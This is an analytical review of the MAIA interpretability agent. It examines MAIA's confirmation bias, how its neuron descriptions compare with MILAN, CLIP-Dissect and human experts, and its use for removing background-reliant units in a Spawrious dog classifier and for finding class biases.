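"A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent" reports that DALL-E 3, a stronger image generator from OpenAI, improved MAIA's descriptions, and concludes that MAIA was limited more by its tools than by its ability to use them. DALL-E 3 did not become the default because commercial tools were prohibitively expensive and limited how often MAIA could call them. MAIA can partly check whether a generated image matches its prompt by using the function that describes images. This function returns each description next to the image's title, which is usually the prompt, so a mismatch should be visible. But it describes only the highlighted regions, and MAIA has to choose to use it.

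### Stopping at the first high activation

MAIA's other main fault is that it sometimes stops testing too early, which better image tools would not fix. If it generates an image with a higher activation than any of the exemplars, it may base its conclusion about the unit on that image alone. In the published example, a single underwater image activated the unit more than the exemplars did, and MAIA gave an overly specific description based on it without further tests. The exemplars were still evidence about the unit, but they no longer had much influence on the answer.

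The safeguards described so far do little in this situation. A new instance of GPT-4V would accurately describe the underwater scene, which would strengthen the wrong conclusion. The reminder in the log appears when activations are below the threshold, so it would not appear after an image whose activation exceeded that of every exemplar. MAIA also did not follow the instruction to run several experiments to confirm a hypothesis before answering.

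One line in the prompt may make the problem worse: "Only update your hypotheses if image activation values are higher than previous experiments." The line is plausibly there to keep the agent from abandoning good hypotheses after weak results. The task is to find what activates the unit most, and a low activation often means only that the image generator made a bad picture.

But a low activation is also the main way to show that a hypothesis is wrong. If MAIA's hypothesis is that a unit responds to dogs, and a clear picture of a dog on a beach barely activates the unit, the hypothesis is too broad. If MAIA followed the line literally, it would keep the hypothesis anyway.

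Hypotheses that are too narrow are even harder to correct. Suppose a unit responds to stripes, its exemplars are all zebras with activations of about 10, and MAIA's hypothesis is "zebras". MAIA generates a striped sofa, which scores 9. This should change the hypothesis to "stripes", but MAIA keeps "zebras" because 9 is not higher than 10. Then a picture of a zebra standing in the sea happens to score 11. MAIA may now update, most obviously to "zebras in water", even though the water may have had no effect. After that, only an image that scores above 11 could change the hypothesis. Similarly, if a unit is polysemantic, MAIA would never add a second concept whose best images score slightly below those of the first.

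GPT-4V evidently does not follow the line strictly. The same prompt contains conflicting instructions, including one to continue until MAIA has proved or disproved every hypothesis. The line also appears in the prompt for finding biases, where part of the task is to find pictures that contain the right object but get a low activation. Following the line strictly would make this nearly impossible, yet MAIA did find such cases. The team's ablations changed the tools but not the prompt, so they do not show how much the line harms MAIA's results. An easy test would be to delete the line and run MAIA again on synthetic neurons, for which the correct labels are known.

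There is good evidence that language models look for confirmation of their guesses without being told to. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a puzzle based on one from a 1960 study by the psychologist Peter Wason. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and has to discover a hidden rule by proposing other triples and learning whether they fit. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10 and 12. That triple fits the guess, but it also fits the rule in Wason's study, which was any three increasing numbers. Trying 1, 2 and 3, which fits the rule but not the guess, would have exposed the mistake.

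The researchers divided the number of tests that went against a model's current guess by the number that agreed with it. GPT-4o had a ratio of 0.25 and found the rule in only 11 per cent of games. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a ratio of 0.66 and found the rule in 73 per cent. In Wason's study, the ratio was 0.24 for people whose first answer was wrong and 1.79 for people who were right the first time. MAIA's situation is somewhat easier, because an activation on a numerical scale carries more information than a yes or no.

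Jhaveri and colleagues point out that testing cases that agree with a guess can still refute it if the truth is narrower. If an agent thinks a unit responds to dogs when it actually responds to dogs on grass, generating dogs in other places will reveal the error. But if the agent thinks the unit responds to zebras when it actually responds to stripes, generating more zebras won't reveal the error. MAIA's underwater description was also too specific, so the useful experiments were pictures without any water, which an agent with confirmation bias is least likely to try.

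Prompts that encourage counterexamples can help. Jhaveri and colleagues tried prompting models to construct a triple that is the opposite of their last one in some respect, or to keep track of two rules, the hidden one and its complement. For the six models that reasoned at length before answering, these prompts raised average success from 42 to 56 per cent. For the five that answered directly, asking for opposites raised average success from 19 to 25 per cent, but tracking two rules lowered it to 13. GPT-4V was closer to this second group, so better prompts alone might not have helped the original MAIA much. They look more promising for an agent built on a recent reasoning model.

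Rott Shaham and colleagues wrote that, despite their safeguards, MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples. They also warned that MAIA's failure to find a problem does not show that there is none. Li and colleagues later automated part of this supervision in SAIA, which keeps MAIA's loop of experiments but adds a stage in which the agent tests its own conclusion.

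## MAIA's neuron descriptions against MILAN and human experts

A description from MAIA costs far more than a caption, so it is worth producing only if it is better. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether it is, using units from three trained networks and synthetic neurons with known answers. They compared MAIA with MILAN, which captions a fixed set of exemplar regions, and with human experts who had the same tools as MAIA. They concluded that MAIA's descriptions predict a unit's behaviour better than MILAN's and about as well as the experts'. The claim about MILAN holds up, although MILAN is easy to beat. The claim about experts holds for some networks and tests, but probably not for others.

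### Three networks, eight researchers

The team picked 100 units at random from each of three networks. ResNet-152 is a classifier trained on labelled photographs, DINO is a vision transformer trained on images without labels, and the third network is the ResNet-50 version of CLIP's image encoder. The units came from a range of layers, in ResNet-152 from the first convolution to the last block, because early layers tend to detect simple patterns and late ones whole objects.

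Eight human researchers described a random quarter of the units, about 25 per network. They received the same prompt as MAIA, wrote Python programs with the same functions, and returned their descriptions in the same format, so the comparison between GPT-4V and a person is fair. But 25 units per network is a small sample. The DINO units came from 11 layers, so the experts saw only two or three from each on average.

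### Scoring a description by its predictions

For real units, the team used a predictive evaluation, which measures how well a description predicts the unit's activation on new images. For each description, GPT-4 writes seven prompts for images that should activate the unit strongly if the description is right, and seven for unrelated, "neutral" images. For the label "intricate masks", the positive prompts include a Venetian mask and a tribal mask, and the neutral ones include a red bus and a field of flowers.

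The prompts for all three descriptions of a unit go into one pool of 42. For each description, a second instance of GPT-4 then picks the seven prompts that fit it best (positive) and the seven that fit it worst (neutral). DALL-E 3 generates the images, and the team averages the unit's activation over each group of seven. A good description should have a high positive average and a low neutral one.

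The pool is meant to catch incomplete descriptions. Suppose a unit responds to both trains and dogs, but one method labels it only "trains". If another method's label mentions dogs, the pool contains dog prompts, and GPT-4 may pick some of them as neutral prompts for "trains". The unit responds strongly to the resulting images, which raises the neutral average for "trains".

The penalty is fairly weak, though. Suppose the pool has 15 prompts for trains, six for dogs and 21 for unrelated things. If GPT-4 picks seven at random from the 27 that don't involve trains, only one or two of them will show dogs. The positive average doesn't fall at all, because seven pictures of trains activate the unit just as strongly whether or not it also responds to dogs. Overly specific labels also lose little for this reason. If a unit responds to stripes and the label is "zebras in water", all seven positive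 pictures will have stripes. The main comparison between methods uses the positive averages, so it rewards describing something that activates the unit more than describing everything that does.

Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. The evaluation mainly compares labelling methods, and how informative it is depends on whether those methods produce relevant prompts. If all three label a spiral detector "seashells", the pool contains plenty of seashells and perhaps no other spirals, and all three get the same fairly good score. The scores are therefore better for ranking the methods than for judging how often any of them is right.

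The evaluation also relies on GPT-4, which writes the prompts and matches them to descriptions, and whose vision version wrote MAIA's descriptions. This may favor MAIA, since GPT-4 may work better with descriptions in its own style than with MILAN's terse captions or a researcher's notes. The choice of image generator puts MAIA at a disadvantage, because it ran its experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its conclusions had to carry over to images from DALL-E 3.

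### How far MAIA gained on MILAN

The table gives the average activation on positive images. In a February 2025 revision, the team added a column for CLIP-Dissect, the one-shot method that matches a unit's activations to words from a list.

| Subject model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
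| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA scored higher than MILAN on all three networks. The size of the differences is hard to interpret because activations have no common scale. A value of 3 may be extreme for one unit and ordinary for another, and units with large activations count for more in the average. The team also averaged the scores after normalising them by activation percentile, which should reduce this problem. They report that MAIA still scored higher than MILAN.

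Much of MAIA's gain over MILAN comes from a few late layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, the positive average rose from 5.41 with MILAN's descriptions to 7.10 with MAIA's. If the five groups of ResNet layers count equally, this block accounts for about two thirds of the gain on that network, and the other four improved by only about 0.2 on average. In the ninth layer of DINO, the average rose from 3.50 to 6.31. In several other layers of the three networks, MAIA did no better than MILAN, or only slightly better.

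The gains may be larger in late layers because late units often respond to objects, which are easy to name and easy for an image generator to draw. A unit in an early layer may respond to diagonal edges or a shade of green, and a picture of a red bus in a street probably contains some of both. Positive and neutral images therefore differ little, even when the description is good. The small gains in early layers could mean that MAIA's descriptions are no better there, or that this test cannot detect the improvement.

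CLIP-Dissect runs no experiments and usually gives a single word, yet it scored within 0.13 of MAIA on ResNet-152 and within 0.05 on CLIP. It tied with MAIA in the last block of ResNet-152, where MAIA's lead over MILAN was largest, so most of MAIA's advantage over MILAN on that network is not evidence that experiments help. MAIA clearly beat both one-shot methods only on DINO, where CLIP-Dissect did worse than MILAN.

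Other studies suggest that MILAN is a weak baseline. In the crowd ratings that Bai and colleagues collected for Describe-and-Dissect, MILAN's labels scored below CLIP-Dissect's. Oikarinen and colleagues reran MAIA with GPT-4o as its backbone and scored eight methods by how well a unit's activation correlates with the presence of the described concept in a photograph. They detected the concept automatically, using an image-text model similar to CLIP. On a ResNet-50, MAIA scored 0.140 and MILAN 0.092, although MAIA's figure covers only 100 randomly chosen units, while most methods' figures cover all 2,048 in the layer. On a vision transformer, MAIA scored 0.150 and MILAN 0.019. MILAN came last on both networks, but the transformer result is partly unfair because MILAN is designed to use a map of activations across the image, and the transformer units supply only a single number.

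MAIA did not do especially well in this study. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.190 and 0.185 on the same two networks. When crowdworkers judged whether the concepts were present, MAIA averaged 0.125, CLIP-Dissect 0.160 and Linear Explanations 0.195. Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, but the study restricted it to one concept per unit. The gap between MAIA and CLIP-Dissect was clear on ResNet-50 but within the margin of error on the transformer. CLIP-Dissect's very poor performance on DINO may therefore have more to do with DINO or with the MAIA team's test than with transformers in general.

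The two teams measured different things. Rott Shaham's prompt asks MAIA for the concepts that activate a unit most, while a correlation over all images also depends on how the unit behaves at middling and low activations. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute MAIA's result partly to this focus on top activations, which they say leads to overly specific descriptions, and partly to the inconsistency of methods that use large language models, which sometimes produce a poor description for a unit. Each team also had its own earlier or current work in the comparison. Four of MAIA's authors had helped build MILAN, while Oikarinen and Weng built both Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect, which came first and second in the study they took part in. I would not put much weight on the exact order, but neither set of results shows a large, general advantage for MAIA over the better one-shot methods.

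### What each tool contributed

Unlike MILAN, MAIA runs experiments, and it also uses a much stronger model to interpret images. The team's tool ablations help separate the effects of these two differences. The team removed or replaced parts of MAIA's library and tested each version on the units that the human researchers had described. One version could look at exemplars but not make new images, another could make images but had no exemplars, and a third used DALL-E 3 instead of Stable Diffusion to generate images. The table gives the average activation on positive images, with the neutral average in brackets.

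| Subject model | Exemplars only | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 (1.54) | 3.56 (1.33) | 4.64 (1.53) |
| DINO | 1.48 (−0.37) | 1.98 (−0.23) | 1.88 (−0.27) |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2.34 (1.90) | 3.62 (1.75) | 4.34 (1.90) |

With exemplars only, MAIA is close to a one-shot method using GPT-4V. On ResNet-152, this version did about as well as the one with Stable Diffusion, so interpreting exemplars well seems to be most of what is needed there. On CLIP, descriptions from exemplars alone raised the activation only 0.44 above neutral, compared with 1.87 for the version with Stable Diffusion. The gap on DINO was between these two. Generating images therefore appears to help on some networks, though the comparison covers only 25 units per network.

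Rott Shaham and colleagues also conclude that exemplars and generated images work best together, on the grounds that neither ablated version matched the full system. The table does not establish this, because it has no separate column for the full system with its default tools. The full system's averages over all the units (3.50, 1.93 and 3.41) are slightly below the Stable Diffusion column on every network, but they cover a different set of units, so they do not refute the claim either. The claim is still plausible, because the text-only agent in FIND did much better on concepts when it started from examples.

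Switching to DALL-E 3 raised the positive average by 1.08 on ResNet-152 and by 0.72 on CLIP, but lowered it by 0.10 on DINO. The drop is too small to suggest that the better generator did harm, but the improvement did not extend to all three networks. The gains on ResNet-152 and CLIP may come partly from the test images, which DALL-E 3 also generated. This version of MAIA had experimented with pictures from the same generator, so it may have learned which DALL-E pictures excite a unit, as well as which concepts do. A test with images from a third generator would show how much of the gain is real. Until then, the team's view that MAIA is limited more by its tools than by its ability to use them has some support, but less than it would appear to have from the ResNet-152 result alone.

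### Synthetic neurons with known answers

For real units, a high score shows only that a description works better than the others it was compared with. The team therefore built synthetic neurons, as they had built functions for FIND, so that they could compare descriptions with ground truth.

Each synthetic neuron combines two existing models. Grounding DINO, an object detector unrelated to the DINO network above, takes an image and a text prompt such as "stripes" and draws boxes around whatever matches. It also scores how well each box matches the text, and this score becomes the neuron's activation. Boxes that score below a threshold are ignored. The second model, SAM, then traces the outline of the object in each box. The software joins these outlines and widens them a little so that the masked image looks like one from a real unit. MAIA can query a synthetic neuron exactly as it queries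 a neuron in ResNet.

The neurons come in three kinds. Some respond to a single concept, such as tails, pizza or the colour blue. Either-or neurons imitate polysemantic units by responding to either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains, or fireworks or whiskers. If both are in the picture, the neuron merges the two masks and returns the mean of the two scores. Conditional neurons respond to one concept only when another is also present. For example, the dog-and-leash neuron highlights the dog and returns the score for "dog" only if it finds a leash. The paper gives the total as 85, but its published list has 88 entries: 45 single-concept, 24 either-or and 19 conditional.

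The benefit of experiments is clearest for conditional neurons. The exemplars of the dog-and-leash neuron all contain a leash, but the mask highlights the dog, so a method that captions the highlighted regions is unlikely to mention the leash. MAIA can generate an image of a dog without a leash and observe that the activation disappears.

The concepts come from MILANNOTATIONS, the human descriptions on which MILAN was trained, so the vocabulary should have been familiar to it. But masks from an object detector may look unlike the ones it learned from, and *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* warns that MILAN's captioner can behave unexpectedly far outside its training domain.

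Synthetic neurons are also easier to describe than many real ones. The team checked by hand that Grounding DINO and SAM could reliably find every concept on the list, which limits the list to things that a short phrase can name. The two models cannot imitate a unit that detects edges, or one that responds to spokes radiating from a centre, whether in a bicycle wheel or a flower, and such units are hard to describe in words. The set also leaves out units that match no clear concept, which Oikarinen and Weng observed in trained networks, so it does not test whether MAIA would invent a concept for one.

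The team scored the descriptions with a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test. Crowdworkers saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the one that matched the label better. For the true label "tail", the options might be "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". Ten people judged each comparison. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73 per cent of the time, the human experts' to MILAN's 83 per cent of the time, and MAIA's to the experts' 53 per cent of the time.

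Rott Shaham and colleagues read the last figure as a slight preference for MAIA, with a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points. That margin cannot be right, because the experts described a quarter of the neurons, or about 21, and ten judgements on each make roughly 210. Even if the judgements were all independent, the margin would be about 7 points either way, so the result is compatible with a modest lead for either side.

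The other two figures suggest that the experts did better than MAIA. The experts beat MILAN 83 per cent of the time, which is odds of about 4.9, and MAIA beat it 73 per cent of the time, which is odds of about 2.7. Under Bradley–Terry, the standard model for paired comparisons, MAIA's odds against the experts are 2.7 divided by 4.9, or 0.55. MAIA should therefore beat them about 36 per cent of the time, well below the actual 53 per cent. The discrepancy may arise because MAIA was compared with MILAN on all the neurons and the experts on only a quarter of them. In any case, a forced choice shows which description is closer to the truth, but not whether either is correct. The predictive evaluation, also run on the synthetic neurons, again put MAIA ahead of MILAN and level with the experts.

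### How close MAIA came to the experts

On real units, the experts were clearly ahead of MAIA on ResNet-152, but MAIA was ahead on CLIP. On ResNet-152, the experts had a positive average of 4.15 to MAIA's 3.50, and MAIA closed a little under half of the gap between MILAN and the experts. The experts still led after normalisation by activation percentile, by 2.34 to 1.63. On CLIP, MAIA led by 3.41 to 3.29, and by 1.9 to 1.4 after normalisation.

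On DINO, MAIA and the experts look tied on positive images, at 1.93 and 1.97, but the printed averages for this network do not fit the layer-by-layer figures. The experts' layer figures average about 2.75, which would put them well ahead. The printed 1.97 could still be correct if the experts' units were spread very unevenly over the layers, which is possible with only 25 units. MAIA's neutral average is printed as 0.54 in both the paper and its February 2025 revision, but the layer figures average about −0.22. The lower value is more likely, because the neutral averages in the DINO ablations all lie between −0.23 and −0.37. It would also improve MAIA's result by widening the gap between positive and neutral images from 1.39 to 2.15.

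A further experiment gives some reason to believe the higher number for the experts. The team asked people to read a description of a unit and pick out the set of images that activates it, with a 25 per cent chance of guessing right. This tests whether people find the description useful, and GPT-4 plays no part in the matching. On DINO, people were right 48 per cent of the time with MILAN's descriptions, 67 per cent with MAIA's and 81 per cent with the experts'. The figures were 66, 78.5 and 85.5 per cent on ResNet-152, and 57, 65 and 70 per cent on CLIP. MAIA beat MILAN on all three networks, which is probably the best evidence that its descriptions are better. The experts scored higher still on all three, but the margins of error appear to be around 4 to 6 points, so their lead over MAIA is convincing on DINO, borderline on ResNet-152 and negligible on CLIP.

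"Comparable to experts" is therefore a reasonable description of MAIA's results on CLIP and on about 21 synthetic neurons with simple concepts, which are the main evidence for the claim. For ResNet-152 and DINO, it is more accurate to place MAIA between MILAN and the experts.

The experts also could not work as they normally would, because they were limited to MAIA's functions and its unreliable image tools. They could not, for instance, collect their own photographs or change activations inside the network. With DALL-E 3, MAIA scored 4.64 on the ResNet units that the experts had described, higher than the experts' 4.15, but the experts had presumably used the weaker generator. Nobody has published the same comparison with good tools for both MAIA and the experts, or with MAIA running on a backbone more recent than GPT-4V.

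Rott Shaham and colleagues regard neuron description as only one of MAIA's uses and chose it for this test because it has established baselines. MAIA can also investigate questions that cannot be answered with a caption, such as whether a unit that seems to detect a dog breed still responds when the background changes.

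## MAIA on spurious features and class biases

Rott Shaham and colleagues asked MAIA this question about 50 units in a dog-breed classifier and refitted the classifier using only the units that passed. Its accuracy on dogs in unfamiliar settings rose from 73.1 to 83.7 per cent. This is probably the best evidence that MAIA's experiments are useful, because the result is a change in a model's accuracy and no language model scored it. They also used MAIA to look for biases in an ImageNet classifier, which produced plausible examples but no measurements.

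### Four breeds and five backgrounds

The dog pictures come from *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for testing whether classifiers rely on backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues wrote prompts that combined a breed with a pose, a fur colour, a place and a time of day. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used a captioning model to discard those without a recognisable dog. MAIA's developers used the O2O-Easy version of the benchmark, in which each breed has its own main background during training and a different one in the test set.

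| Breed | Main training background | Test background |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Desert | Dirt |
| Dachshund | Jungle | Snow |
| Labrador | Dirt | Desert |
| Corgi | Snow | Jungle |

On average, 92 per cent of a breed's training pictures have that breed's main background. The other 8 per cent show the dog on a beach, a background all four breeds share. In the test pictures, each breed appears on another breed's main training background, which makes the test harder than if the backgrounds were reshuffled at random. A classifier that used only the background would get about 94 per cent of the training pictures right and every test picture wrong.

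The team trained the subject model, a small image classifier called ResNet-18, for one pass through these pictures. It scored 73.1 per cent on the test set, which means it had learned a lot about dogs, but the background still caused errors fairly often. Lynch and colleagues saw the same kind of error in a harder version of the benchmark, where their classifier mistook bulldogs in the mountains for dachshunds, the breed that appeared in the mountains in its training images.

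Earlier work gives good reason to think that removing units could help. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that ordinary training produces features for both the object and the background. The network may therefore already contain good dog detectors, and its last layer may give too much weight to the background. Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), refits only the last layer, using a small dataset in which every combination of class and background is equally common. Someone has to collect that dataset and know which background is in each picture. MAIA's developers wanted to find out whether an agent could reduce the network's reliance on the background without such a dataset.

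### Sorting 50 units

The last hidden layer of ResNet-18 has 512 units, and the team first narrowed these down to 50. This also kept the cost down, since running MAIA on all 512 would cost roughly $330 to $590 at the prices that Oikarinen and colleagues later paid. To choose the 50, they fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the breed from a weighted sum of the units' activations, with an ℓ1 penalty. The regression picks the weights w that minimise

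prediction error + λ Σ|w|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A high λ drives many weights to exactly zero, which removes those units from the model. The team adjusted λ until 50 units were left.

They fitted this regression on 2,534 validation pictures with the same skewed backgrounds as the training data. The 50 units are therefore the most useful for predicting breeds in biased data. A snow detector would be a strong candidate for selection, because only corgis appear in snow.

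MAIA then examined each of the 50 units separately. The units' exemplars came from the same biased pictures, so they often don't show whether a unit detects the breed or the background. The exemplars of a snow detector would all show corgis in snow. A perfect corgi detector that ignored the background would have about one beach picture among its 15 exemplars, but more than a quarter of the time (0.92¹⁵ ≈ 0.29) it would have none, and its exemplars would be as snowy as the snow detector's. MAIA can tell the two units apart by generating images of a corgi in the jungle and a labrador in the snow.

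The prompt defines a unit as "selective" if it activates for only one breed and does so in a variety of settings, and as "spurious" otherwise. MAIA often generated images of all four breeds in several environments, and when the exemplars all had the same background, it tested the effect of that background. The team told MAIA to answer "spurious" if it was unsure, which was sensible given its tendency to settle on a hypothesis too early. Dropping a good unit probably does little harm, because other units carry similar information, while keeping a background detector can mislead the refitted classifier.

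This definition of "spurious" is broader than the usual one. A unit that detects short legs would respond to both corgis and dachshunds, so MAIA should reject it, even though legs are part of the dog. Some of the rejected units may therefore not have responded to backgrounds at all.

MAIA judged 22 of the 50 units selective. The team fitted a logistic regression on those 22, this time without a penalty, using the same unbalanced validation images.

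### What the controls rule out

The table gives the results from the published version of the paper, in which Rott Shaham and colleagues added two comparisons with one-shot methods.

| Units to choose from | How the team chose | Units kept | Balanced data | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | Original model | 512 | No | 73.1 |
| ℓ1 top 50 | All of them | 50 | No | 77.9 |
| ℓ1 top 50 | At random | 22 | No | 70.5 ± 5 |
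| ℓ1 top 50 | Stronger ℓ1 penalty | 22 | No | 75.7 |
| ℓ1 top 50 | MILAN | 23 | No | 78.6 |
| ℓ1 top 50 | MILAN with GPT-4V | 23 | No | 69.0 |
| ℓ1 top 50 | MAIA | 22 | No | **83.7** |
| All 512 | Tuned ℓ1 penalty | 147 | Yes | 83.0 |
| All 512 | ℓ1 penalty set for 22 units | 22 | Yes | 86.5 |

Nearly half of the total gain came from steps taken before MAIA was used. Cutting the 512 units to 50 and refitting raised accuracy by 4.8 points, and MAIA's selection then added another 5.8.

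Using fewer units does not by itself explain MAIA's gain, since random subsets of 22 units did worse on average than all 50. The team drew 100 of these subsets. If the ±5 is their standard deviation, MAIA's result is about 2.6 standard deviations above their mean, and fewer than one random subset in a hundred would be expected to do as well.

The row with the stronger ℓ1 penalty tests whether a standard statistical method could have found an equally good set of 22 units. It scored 8 points below MAIA, but the two models differ in how they were fitted as well as in which units they use. The ℓ1 model kept its penalty, which shrinks the remaining weights, while MAIA's units were refitted without one. Refitting the ℓ1 method's 22 units without a penalty would have separated the two effects. The comparison with the 50 units has the same problem, because that model also kept its penalty. The random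 subsets had no penalty, so they are the cleaner control.

The two MILAN rows matter most to the case for agents. Both methods used precomputed exemplars without running experiments, and the second, which used MAIA's own backbone, GPT-4V, did no better than chance. This supports running experiments more strongly than the neuron description results do, since MAIA described ResNet-152 neurons about as well with exemplars alone as with generated images. The difference makes sense because the exemplars in Spawrious nearly always show a breed and its background together.

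But these are single selections, and the accuracy of a set of 22 units evidently varies a lot. MAIA's 5.1-point lead over the original MILAN is about the size of the spread among random subsets. Oddly, GPT-4V did 9.6 points worse than MILAN, even though it is a much stronger model than MILAN's captioner. Some of these differences are probably due to luck. Repeating the experiment with several trained networks and several runs of MAIA would show how much, but no other team appears to have repeated it.

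The last two rows show how well the classifier could do with balanced data. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe MAIA's accuracy as approaching that of fine-tuning on such data, which is fair, since it falls between the two results. However, they used only 320 pictures at a time for the balanced method and averaged the accuracy over ten such sets. Kirichenko and colleagues' original method combines models trained on several balanced sets, which would probably have done better. The 86.5 per cent is therefore a conservative estimate of what balanced data can achieve.

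The paper also states that MAIA had no access to unbiased examples. MAIA had no balanced dataset, but about 200 of the 2,534 validation pictures show dogs on the shared beach, where the background gives no clue to the breed. The final regression and the other regressions fitted on unbalanced data all used these pictures, so the pictures do not explain MAIA's advantage. They may still have made the task easier than if each breed had appeared only against its usual background.

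### What MAIA knew in advance

MAIA's prompt reveals most of the problem, but not which breed was paired with which background. It names the four breeds and lists all five backgrounds in which the network saw them during training: beach, desert, muddy park, jungle and snow. It also defines dependence on anything other than the dog as spurious, and suggests testing "different dog breeds or background features".

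A short script could generate a few pictures of each of the 20 combinations of four breeds and five backgrounds, measure each unit's activation, and keep the units that respond to one breed on every background. This would need no hypotheses and no vision-language model. The table doesn't include this control, so the experiment supports testing units on generated images more clearly than it supports having an agent choose the tests. An agent should have a larger advantage when nobody knows what the spurious feature is, as when Bykov and colleagues' carton unit turned out to respond to Chinese text, but Spawrious doesn't test that case.

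The team listed the environments to stop MAIA from generating pictures very unlike the training data, such as close-ups or unrelated dog breeds, on which a unit's activation might mean little. An auditor with access to the training data could usually write a similar list. But that person would then already suspect the background, and the agent's contribution would be to sort the units.

The choice of image generator helped too. MAIA used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Lynch and colleagues had generated the training data with version 1.4. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that the two versions are distinct, but MAIA's pictures were likely to resemble the training data much more closely than if the classifier had learned from photographs. The test pictures were also generated. For a classifier of X-rays or satellite images, the same generator would probably make much less convincing test images.

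### Other ways to manage without group labels

A group label, such as "corgi on snow", gives both an image's class and its spurious feature. Many methods for reducing reliance on spurious features need these labels, which are expensive to collect and require someone to know what the spurious feature is.

On O2O-Easy with a ResNet-18, Lynch and colleagues report 72.2 per cent for ordinary training, close to the 73.1 per cent of MAIA's subject model. Their best methods, CORAL and CausIRL, reached 83.9 and 84.2 per cent, about the same as MAIA. Neither needs background labels, but both require a record of which of two training sets each image came from. Beaches appear in 3 per cent of the images in one set and 13 per cent in the other. CORAL penalises differences between the sets in the averages and correlations of the network's features, to reduce its reliance on features that depend on the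 mix of backgrounds. MAIA's developers pooled the two sets, so MAIA matched these methods with less information about the images, though with more information in its prompt.

A better-trained network has much less room for improvement. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports 93.3 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on the same version of the benchmark with no special method. Lynch and colleagues got only 77.5 per cent with the same architecture, so the details of training can matter more than the choice of remedy. CLIP scored 93.4 per cent with no training on the dataset. MAIA's ten-point improvement therefore shows what it could do for one fairly weak classifier, and gains of that size should not be expected in general.

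Roder and Schweighofer's own method, AutoBackSwap, needs no group labels. A small network learns to separate dogs from backgrounds from 400 pictures in which people have marked roughly where the dog is. The program then cuts out the dogs, fills in the holes they leave, and pastes them onto other backgrounds to make new training data. AutoBackSwap scored 95.8 per cent on O2O-Easy. It works only if the spurious feature is in the background, and a person has to know this beforehand.

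Their results also suggest where an agent might be more useful. In the benchmark's many-to-many versions, pairs of breeds share training backgrounds, and no background common to all breeds breaks the link between breed and background. On the hardest of these versions, ordinary training scored 74.9 per cent. DFR scored only 67.7 per cent, and AFR, a variant that weights images by the original model's errors instead of using group labels, scored 68.5. AutoBackSwap reached 85.7 per cent by creating the missing combinations. MAIA could also generate images of breeds on backgrounds they never appeared with in training, so this version would be a more demanding and informative test than O2O-Easy.

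The closest alternative to MAIA's selection of units is *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025), which needs only class labels and no image generator. For each unit and each class, it computes

δ = median activation on misclassified images − median activation on correctly classified images

using images of that class only. If δ is positive, the unit tends to be more active when the model gets the class wrong, and the method treats it as biased. It then sets such units to zero and refits the last layer. Take a classifier that has learned to expect waterbirds on water. It misclassifies waterbirds on land, and a unit that detects land is active on those errors but not on the correct images. Its δ is positive, so the method removes it.

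This takes far less computation than running an agent, but it relies entirely on the errors in the available data. In Spawrious, a corgi that the model misclassifies during validation is probably on a beach, where the model's usual cue, snow, is missing. A snow detector would be inactive on those pictures and active on the correctly classified ones. Its δ for corgis would be negative, which Zheng and colleagues take to mean that a unit is relevant to the class, so their method would probably keep the snow detector. MAIA could expose the same unit with one picture of a labrador in the snow. Zheng and colleagues' method would work better than MAIA if the data contained many varied errors, or if the spurious feature were hard for an image generator to draw.

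Language models can also sort components by their labels alone. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) does this for 4,096 directions in the last four layers of a CLIP model. A program gives each direction a short list of concepts, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scores from 1 to 5 how strongly the list relates to backgrounds or locations. The program then switches off every direction that scores at least 3. The aim is to make CLIP more robust on Waterbirds, a dataset of water and land birds pasted onto matching or mismatched backgrounds. Hernandez and colleagues did something similar when they searched MILAN's labels for words like "text" and deleted the units they found. The 2026 method scales to thousands of components, but it would not catch a label that names the bird and wrongly leaves out the water.

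### Treating a class as a unit

The second application needed no change to MAIA's tools, because MAIA can query a classifier's output for a class just as it queries an internal unit. MAIA was given the name of a class, generated images, and received the probability that the classifier, ResNet-152, assigned to that class for each image.

MAIA's prompt describes two kinds of bias to look for: settings in which the output is relatively high but only for part of the class, and settings in which it is relatively low even though the object is present. The suggested biases relate to gender, ethnicity, context and breed. MAIA's final answer is a description of the bias instead of a label.

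MIT CSAIL describes the result for one class, the labrador retriever. MAIA found that the classifier was likely to mislabel images of black labradors, which suggests a bias towards dogs with yellow fur. Someone looking only at exemplars could easily miss such a bias. If yellow labradors get the highest probabilities, all 15 exemplars may be yellow, and they would not show how the classifier treats black ones.

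The experiment does not show why the probability falls. The classifier computes a score z for every class and turns these scores into probabilities:

p(labrador) = exp(z_labrador) / Σ exp(z_j)

where the sum covers all 1,000 classes. The probability can fall because the labrador score is lower or because another class has a higher score. ImageNet also includes the flat-coated retriever, which is usually black. The classifier might recognise a black labrador perfectly well as a labrador but give an even higher score to the other breed. That would still be an error, but the remedy would be to teach the classifier to distinguish the two breeds, which more pictures of black labradors might not achieve. MAIA would have to query the outputs for other breeds to find out.

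A classifier can also label an image correctly while giving that label a low probability. If the labrador probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4, labrador may still be the top label. MAIA sees only one output at a time, so a claim about misclassification needs a further check.

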